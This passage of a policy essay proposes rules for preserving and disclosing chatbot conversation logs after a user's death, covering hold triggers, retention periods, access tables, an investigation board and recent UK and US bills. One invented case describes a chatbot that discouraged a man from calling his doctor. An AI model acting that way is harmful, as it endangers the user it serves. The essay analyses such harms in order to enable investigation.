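A company can also use a voluntary report as a reason not to release the underlying records. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked OpenAI for logs about its security incidents, and OpenAI referred him to METR's report and other published documents. Casar called the response insufficient and told Altman, "You have failed to release the logs".

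A company facing a wrongful-death suit would probably give an outside investigator less access than METR received. Its lawyers would worry that the family could demand the investigator's notes, and the company would have promised its user some privacy.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

METR depended on OpenAI's staff to explain what the records meant and how the company had selected them. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) linked the three to the Hugging Face investigation in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

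OpenAI said its own inquiry found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

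The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers also feared that communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

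Exactly what the three shared isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right. A company needs rules to protect its secrets and its users' chats, and a researcher with good motives can still break those rules. But if staff don't know which answers could get them fired, they will tend to say less to an investigator, even one the company invited.

Existing law gives limited help to employees who want to speak to independent investigators. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but not to an outside nonprofit such as METR. An employee legally required to answer an official investigator's questions would be in a stronger position, because the company could hardly treat those answers as a breach of its confidentiality policy. The employee might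 still fear that the company would find another reason to dismiss them.

### Proposals for an investigation board

In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. In 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It brought together officials and experts from technology companies but had no power to issue subpoenas.

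The cyber board still produced some tough findings, including its 2024 conclusion that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. Critics objected that some members worked for companies with a commercial interest in the results, although members could withdraw from particular reviews. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were examining an intrusion into US telephone networks. An AI board would be better protected from such a dismissal if Congress created it by statute and gave its members fixed terms.

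In response to the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the administration to open an independent investigation with help from outside auditors, MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The request covered one incident, and a permanent board would be a much larger step. The LessWrong reader who disputed METR's independence went further and suggested that the law should require companies to accept "NTSB-level access" once an incident reaches a certain severity.

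The threshold would determine whether such a board could help the families of people who died after using a chatbot. If legislators copied the definitions in California's incident-reporting law, the board would rarely see a death that followed months of private conversation. Under HSSIB's test, which is whether an incident may affect other people's safety, the board could investigate such a death without waiting for a mass disaster.

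A board would face good objections even with a suitable threshold. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators with access to confidential records may lack the expertise to analyse them. Few outsiders could check the regulators' work, so Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. Companies could also object that a collection of model secrets and disturbing private chats would attract hackers.

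Users have reason to worry that the police might seek their conversations from a government board without getting a warrant. To study near misses, the board would read conversations by people whom nobody suspects of a crime. It would need strict limits on sharing them, with a narrow exception for an immediate danger to someone's life.

If an existing regulator investigated, staff would have reason to be guarded, because it could also punish their company. The EU's AI Office, for example, can already demand information from the largest AI companies, but it can also punish them. The same problem could arise in England, where a review for the government recommended in July 2025 that HSSIB move into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The move might save money and avoid duplication, but a nurse could reasonably question how separate the investigator was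 from the regulator.

A board might also slow families down. NTSB investigations often take one to two years, and a chatbot company could ask a judge to pause a lawsuit until a similar investigation finished. In California, relatives generally have two years to file a wrongful-death claim, so those who waited for a board's report could lose the right to sue.

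## Writing rules for retention and disclosure

A legislature could set rules for keeping and disclosing chatbot logs without first creating an investigation board. The law would need to specify when companies must stop deleting a dead person's chats, how long they must keep them, whom they must give them to and what happens if they refuse. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass it, because state law can't override the Stored Communications Act if courts decide that the Act covers chatbots.

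### What should stop the deletion

The broadest rule would make companies keep every chat that a user deletes, so the logs would be available even if nobody noticed a death in time. But it would make the delete button close to meaningless, and someone who deletes a chat about a violent partner may urgently want it gone.

A safety flag is a narrower trigger and can work before anyone has died, but it fails when the system doesn't detect the risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes 2026 tests, using more than 4,000 prompts, in which testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and received no alerts. OpenAI objected that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which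 relays a Reuters report, the testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive chats produced an alert.

OpenAI may have flagged some of these chats internally without alerting a parent. Still, a law that relied on flags alone could easily miss a new user in crisis. Having staff confirm every flag would remove some mistakes, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

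A decision the company has already made is a firmer trigger for preservation. The law could require a company to preserve the log whenever it bans a user for threatening violence or refers one to the police. OpenAI notifies parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats, so it presumably records those decisions.

Anyone should be able to report a death by giving the account's email address and some evidence, such as a death notice. A false report, perhaps from an angry former partner, would do little harm because preserving chats doesn't show them to anyone. The company could also write to the account and end the hold if the user replied and proved who they were.

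An official notice is the most reliable trigger, but officials have to know where to send it. The British scheme for children's deaths partly solves this by letting ministers list kinds of services that Ofcom must notify even when the coroner has not named one. In its *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) memorandum on human rights, the UK Government says it expects the list to follow Ofcom's annual research on the services children use most. That would help parents who don't know which chatbot their child used, if the list includes chatbots.

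The best law would require companies to keep a user's records after a reported death, an official notice or a ban for violence, but would not apply to ordinary deletions or unreviewed flags. Its main sentence could read: "A company that learns of a user's death must, within two working days, stop deleting that user's records, including deleted chats it still holds."

### How many people each trigger would affect

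OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Its latest published estimate of suicidal planning seems to be the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October 2025. It put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. If that share has not changed, the number of people is:

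1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 a week

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 840,000 people. Some users belong to both groups, so the combined total is below 2.64 million.

Estimating the number of deaths requires rougher assumptions. Worldwide, about 8 people in 1,000 die each year, but ChatGPT's users are probably younger than average, so suppose 3 in 1,000 of them die each year. That gives 3.6 million deaths a year. Suppose also that relatives report one in 50 of these deaths to OpenAI, or 72,000 a year. The table compares the triggers under these assumptions.

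| Trigger | People affected in a week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A hold on everyone's chats | 1.2 billion | All weekly users |
| Every deletion | 60 million | Assumes that one user in 20 deletes a chat each week |
| A flag for suicidal planning | 1.8 million | OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% |
| Every user's death | 69,000 | 3.6 million a year |
| A reported death | 1,400 | 72,000 a year |
| Automatic notice of a child's death in England and Wales | 10 at most | The government's projection of about 500 a year |

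The difference grows if the company keeps each record for a year. Reported deaths would put 72,000 accounts on hold, or 0.006% of the number of weekly users. Flags would cover between 1.8 million people, if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 93.6 million, if different users did each week.

Nearly all the people flagged would still be alive. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If that rate applied to ChatGPT's users, about 2,100 of them would die by suicide each week, whether or not the chatbot contributed. A flag trigger would retain the chats of roughly 870 people for each of those deaths.

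Real flags would also catch people who are in no danger. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of rare conversations means accepting some false positives. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 1.8 million people who show signs of planning and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.62 million people, miss 180,000, and wrongly flag almost 12 million, so only about 12% of the flagged users would really show signs of planning.

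The assumptions about deaths could be far off without changing the conclusion. Even if relatives reported every death, the company would hold 3.6 million accounts over a year, all belonging to users who had died.

### How long to keep the record

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. They point to Anthropic's 30-day period for inputs and outputs as a model. They also suggest longer storage where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, for example when an AI agent makes purchases or reads weapons-related content, even if nobody has reported a problem.

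The extendable default suits chatbots well, but longer storage for risky subjects is a worse fit because the company would keep conversations about suicide or abuse the longest, and users may most want to delete those. A better rule would be to keep all deleted chats for the same period and extend it only after one of the triggers occurs.

Most large companies now keep logs for no more than thirty days. Thirty days would be a reasonable default if the law made it the minimum instead. A fixed minimum would slightly reduce everyone's privacy, but families could rely on the logs being kept until a known date.

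A one-year hold is safer than a six-month hold for accounts that a company bans for threatening violence. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the killings, so a six-month hold starting at the ban would have ended before they happened.

Keeping logs for two years after a death would match the time that relatives in California generally have to sue. The British Parliament chose a much shorter initial period, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the argument over it. Baroness Kidron, who campaigned with bereaved parents, told the House of Lords that 45% of inquests take more than six months and 18% take more than a year. Parents would have to keep track of the deadline and worry that somebody might forget to extend the hold.

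The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the first six months only have to give a coroner time to decide whether the data is relevant. A coroner can then extend the hold without applying to anyone, and should do so if in doubt. Levitt justified the shorter period by saying that a hold also covers the people the child exchanged messages with.

That reason is weaker for chatbots, since there is normally no other person in the conversation. Shorter holds also need more extensions. If all 500 deaths led to inquests of typical length, a six-month hold would need extending in 225 cases and a one-year hold in 90, and somebody could forget any of these extensions. The law could remove most of that risk by requiring the company to warn the coroner and the family 60 days before a hold ends, and to keep the log until the coroner replies.

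Companies can keep technical records longer because these records contain little about any user. A company could keep its system instructions and a list of model changes for five years, and a working copy of each retired model for two years. Without such a rule, an expert can test the advice alleged in Bowen Wan's case only if OpenAI chose to keep the retired model.

Zero data retention needs its own rule. Ezell and colleagues accept that it may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility criteria could at least reduce misuse. For a consumer chatbot, the law could allow the model's supplier to retain no data only if the app's developer keeps the conversation.

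### Who receives what

The hardest choice is what to do when an adult dies without leaving instructions. RUFADAA's consent rule protects the user's privacy, while the Massachusetts bill would favour access. But an absolute consent rule would also protect the company, because the company could withhold evidence of its own chatbot's conduct.

A compromise would keep the consent rule for the full history and make an exception for chats that may help explain the death. A neutral reviewer would read the log and release those passages. If the user had refused all access in writing, only a court or an official investigator could get them.

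The company could avoid many of these disputes by asking users for their wishes while they are alive. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Users could also state on the same screen whether that person may read their chats after they die.

The table applies these choices. The deadlines run from a complete request, and the 30 days for families are half of RUFADAA's usual 60.

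| Requester | Part of the record | Proof required | Deadline | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reporting a death | Confirmation of the hold, but no chats | Account identifier and evidence of the death | 2 working days | Showing that the hold exists |
| Executor, with the user's consent | Saved chats, memories and account details | Death certificate, authority to act and the user's instruction | 30 days | Settling the estate, understanding the death, legal claims |
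| Executor, without instructions | Dates and account details; passages about the death from a reviewer | Death certificate and authority to act | 30 days; 60 for the passages | The same |
| Parent of a child who died | Saved and deleted chats, flags and review notes | Death certificate and proof of parenthood | 30 days | Any lawful use, with other people's names removed |
| Family of someone the user killed | Passages about the victim or the killing; related flags and decisions | Police or coroner's confirmation and an adjudicator's order | 30 days after the order | Understanding the death, legal claims; publication with permission |
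| Police | Whatever the warrant covers | Warrant | Set by the warrant | The criminal investigation |
| Coroner | Any record relevant to the death | Formal notice | 30 days | The inquest |
| Regulator | Policies, totals and flags; chats where the law allows | Written demand | 30 days | Enforcement |
| Safety investigator | Technical records and a de-identified log; the full log if necessary | Notice under the investigator's own law | 14 days; 30 for the full log | Finding causes and preventing deaths |

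Reporters would still depend on families and courts for access to the logs. The table omits journalists because a right for any reporter to read a dead person's chats would be very hard to limit.

Van Kempen and colleagues propose three principles for dead users' data. The permitted uses follow one of them, that companies should use the data only for transparent purposes and with the person's consent. Another is a right to verifiable deletion after death or long inactivity. Immediate deletion would destroy the evidence, so the law should let the hold run first and then require deletion, unless an heir has a right to keep the chats.

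### Disputes, refusals and missing records

If the company decides disputes about its own records, it can delay without much risk. A judge is independent, but going to court may cost more than a family can afford. The better first step is an adjudicator with legal training, whom the company pays for but doesn't choose. The adjudicator would decide within 30 days, and either side could appeal to a court.

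A company that refuses a request should have 14 days to give written reasons. It should also list the records it holds by type and date, without revealing their contents, because a family can't challenge a decision to withhold a reviewer's note if they don't know the note exists.

For missed deadlines, a daily fine that rises with the company's revenue would give it a reason to answer.

Lost records need a stricter rule than the federal one, because families will rarely be able to prove that a company meant to destroy evidence. Once a company has confirmed a hold on a named account, the law could require it to prove that any loss was accidental. If it couldn't, a court could presume that the missing chats were unfavourable to it. This is reasonable for one account that the company has promised in writing to protect, though it would be unfair as a rule for all of its millions of accounts.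 A relative who wiped the user's phone should face the same presumption.

None of this would work across borders without an agreement between governments. In the Lords, Kidron read out part of a letter in which another British minister wrote that "Interpretation of the SCA is not settled" (the SCA is the Stored Communications Act). British officials were discussing the problem with Ofcom and the companies. Kidron complained that the letter mentioned no talks with American ministers, although the previous government had called the issue a priority almost two years earlier. Congress could solve much of the problem by letting companies answer foreign coroners directly, with conditions to stop other governments from abusing the exception.

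### Three invented cases

Suppose a 15-year-old boy in Leeds dies by suicide on a Sunday, and the coroner learns of his death on Monday. His mother knows that he used ChatGPT and reports the death to OpenAI on Wednesday, so the company has until Friday to stop deleting his chats. She doesn't know about the companion app on his tablet. Under the British rules, which are not yet fully in force, the coroner would have until the following Monday to notify Ofcom, and Ofcom's notice would reach the app only if the app was on the list. Any chats the app erases within 48 hours would be gone by then.

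The rule entitling parents to a dead child's chatbot log within 30 days needs an exception. If the log suggests that someone at home harmed the child, the company should send it to the coroner and child protection staff first. For example, a boy's ChatGPT log might show that he was afraid of his stepfather, who still lives with the boy's mother and a younger daughter. Sending the log to the house could put the girl in danger.

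In the second case, a 41-year-old man deletes one group of chats on 1 May and another on 25 May. He dies on 10 June without leaving instructions. His sister, who has authority to act for his estate, reports his death on 15 June, and the company stops deletion by 17 June. The first group is probably gone because its 30-day retention period ended on 31 May. The second group is safe because the company had to keep it until at least 24 June.

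In the second group, the reviewer finds a conversation in which the chatbot discouraged him from calling his doctor. The reviewer releases it and withholds the rest, which is about an affair. If none of the chats had shed light on his death, his sister would have received only their dates and the reviewer's word that they were irrelevant, which she might never fully believe. The alternative is to let her read everything he deleted, and his decision to delete it deserves some weight.

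The third case is the woman who killed her neighbour. The company's reviewer closed her flag without banning her, so nothing would have triggered a hold before the killing. She had deleted her chats 12 days earlier, and the 30-day minimum would keep them until 18 days after the killing. A report of her death would trigger a hold on them, so her brother or the neighbour's husband would have more than two weeks to write to the company.

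The husband then asks for her log. The police confirm that she killed his wife, and the brother objects on behalf of the estate. The adjudicator appoints a reviewer, who reads the chats from before and after the model update. The husband receives the passages about his wife, the chatbot's replies, the flag and the note explaining why it was closed. He receives the user's chats about her own health only if they help explain the killing. If the adjudicator rules on day 80, the husband could have the passages by day 110 without having to sue.

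The husband could use the logs against the estate that the brother has to protect. That is uncomfortable for the brother, but the husband could seek the same evidence in a lawsuit, and getting it sooner might show him that he has no claim worth bringing.

### Where the bills of 2025 and 2026 fit

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, comes closest to these rules. It covers official notices and the length of a hold, but only for children, and it leaves disclosure to the existing scheme. SoGlos' *'No platform gets a free pass'* reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, phoned Ellen Roome in February to tell her preservation would become automatic.

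The Massachusetts bill covers a later step, a representative's access to whatever the company still holds.

Most American chatbot bills are about living users. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts them by 19 kinds of provision, such as age checks, parental consent and limits on advertising. None of the 19 covers access after a death, although an individual bill could still contain such a rule. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists data protection among the main requirements in these bills, including collecting less data, encrypting what is collected and not selling chat logs. These rules would protect a log while it exists but wouldn't preserve it for a family.

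The CHATBOT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give parents more control while a child is alive. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that children under 13 would need a family account and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open one. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes the bill as a way for parents to limit harmful features and protect privacy. If a child died, a parent with access to the family account might already have part of the record, but would still need another law to get review notes or deleted chats.

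Other proposals would make access harder. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, supports a model People-First Chatbot Bill that covers users of all ages and limits what companies can do with their chat logs. The federal version, published by the Consumer Federation of America, would bar government bodies from compelling a company to produce these logs, with exceptions. Those exceptions would need to cover coroners and safety investigators, as well as police with a warrant, or the bill's privacy protections would block inquiries into users' deaths.

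A California State Assembly committee analysed a companion chatbot bill that defines an "ephemeral mode", in which the company permanently deletes a conversation within 48 hours. This mode is useful to living users, and the 30-day minimum should make an exception for it, but even a relative who writes on the third day after a death would be too late to save those chats.

### Objections from privacy advocates, companies and families

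Privacy advocates can object that any store of intimate conversations will attract people who want to misuse it. TagTeam's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* makes this argument about the archives that family accounts would create, which could interest hackers, identity thieves and litigants. This is a very good argument against keeping every deleted or flagged chat. It has less force against a hold on the accounts of people who have died, which would add very little to what companies already store. Companies should still keep those logs in a separate encrypted system.

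A more serious problem with the rule for parents is that it may discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot. A law could give older teenagers some say, perhaps by letting a 16-year-old ask for a reviewer to read the log before the parents do. That would protect the teenager's secrets, but grieving parents would have to go through a stranger to see their child's last conversations.

Companies will object to the cost and to the risk of releasing a log to the wrong person. The UK Government's memorandum says services may have to change their deletion systems and spend money, but describes the burden on each provider as relatively low at 500 deaths a year. The wider rules would cost more. If OpenAI received 72,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about 80 full-time staff. A company with 1.2 billion users can afford that, but an app company with three employees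 might need longer deadlines and a shared service to check documents.

A company might also fear that a full record of its decisions would help families sue, so its staff may write less down. The law should therefore require a short written reason whenever a reviewer closes a serious flag. The reviewer in the invented case might have looked again if she had needed to explain why the chat was harmless.

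Bereaved families worry, by contrast, that officials and reviewers will miss what matters. Kidron argued that the new British law gives coroners too much freedom to decide that a child's data is irrelevant, when few professionals understand how much material is online or how quickly it can disappear. Levitt promised to ask the Chief Coroner to consider guidance on when an exception is appropriate. Letting families trigger a hold themselves is a better safeguard, because it still works if the coroner makes a mistake.

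Families may also doubt that these rules will arrive in time to help them. Kidron quoted a father who met two ministers a year apart and concluded that "Nothing had changed except the size of the room", which was larger to fit more bereaved parents. Legislators could pass the duty to preserve chats first, because preserving them doesn't disclose them to anyone, and take longer to decide who may read them.
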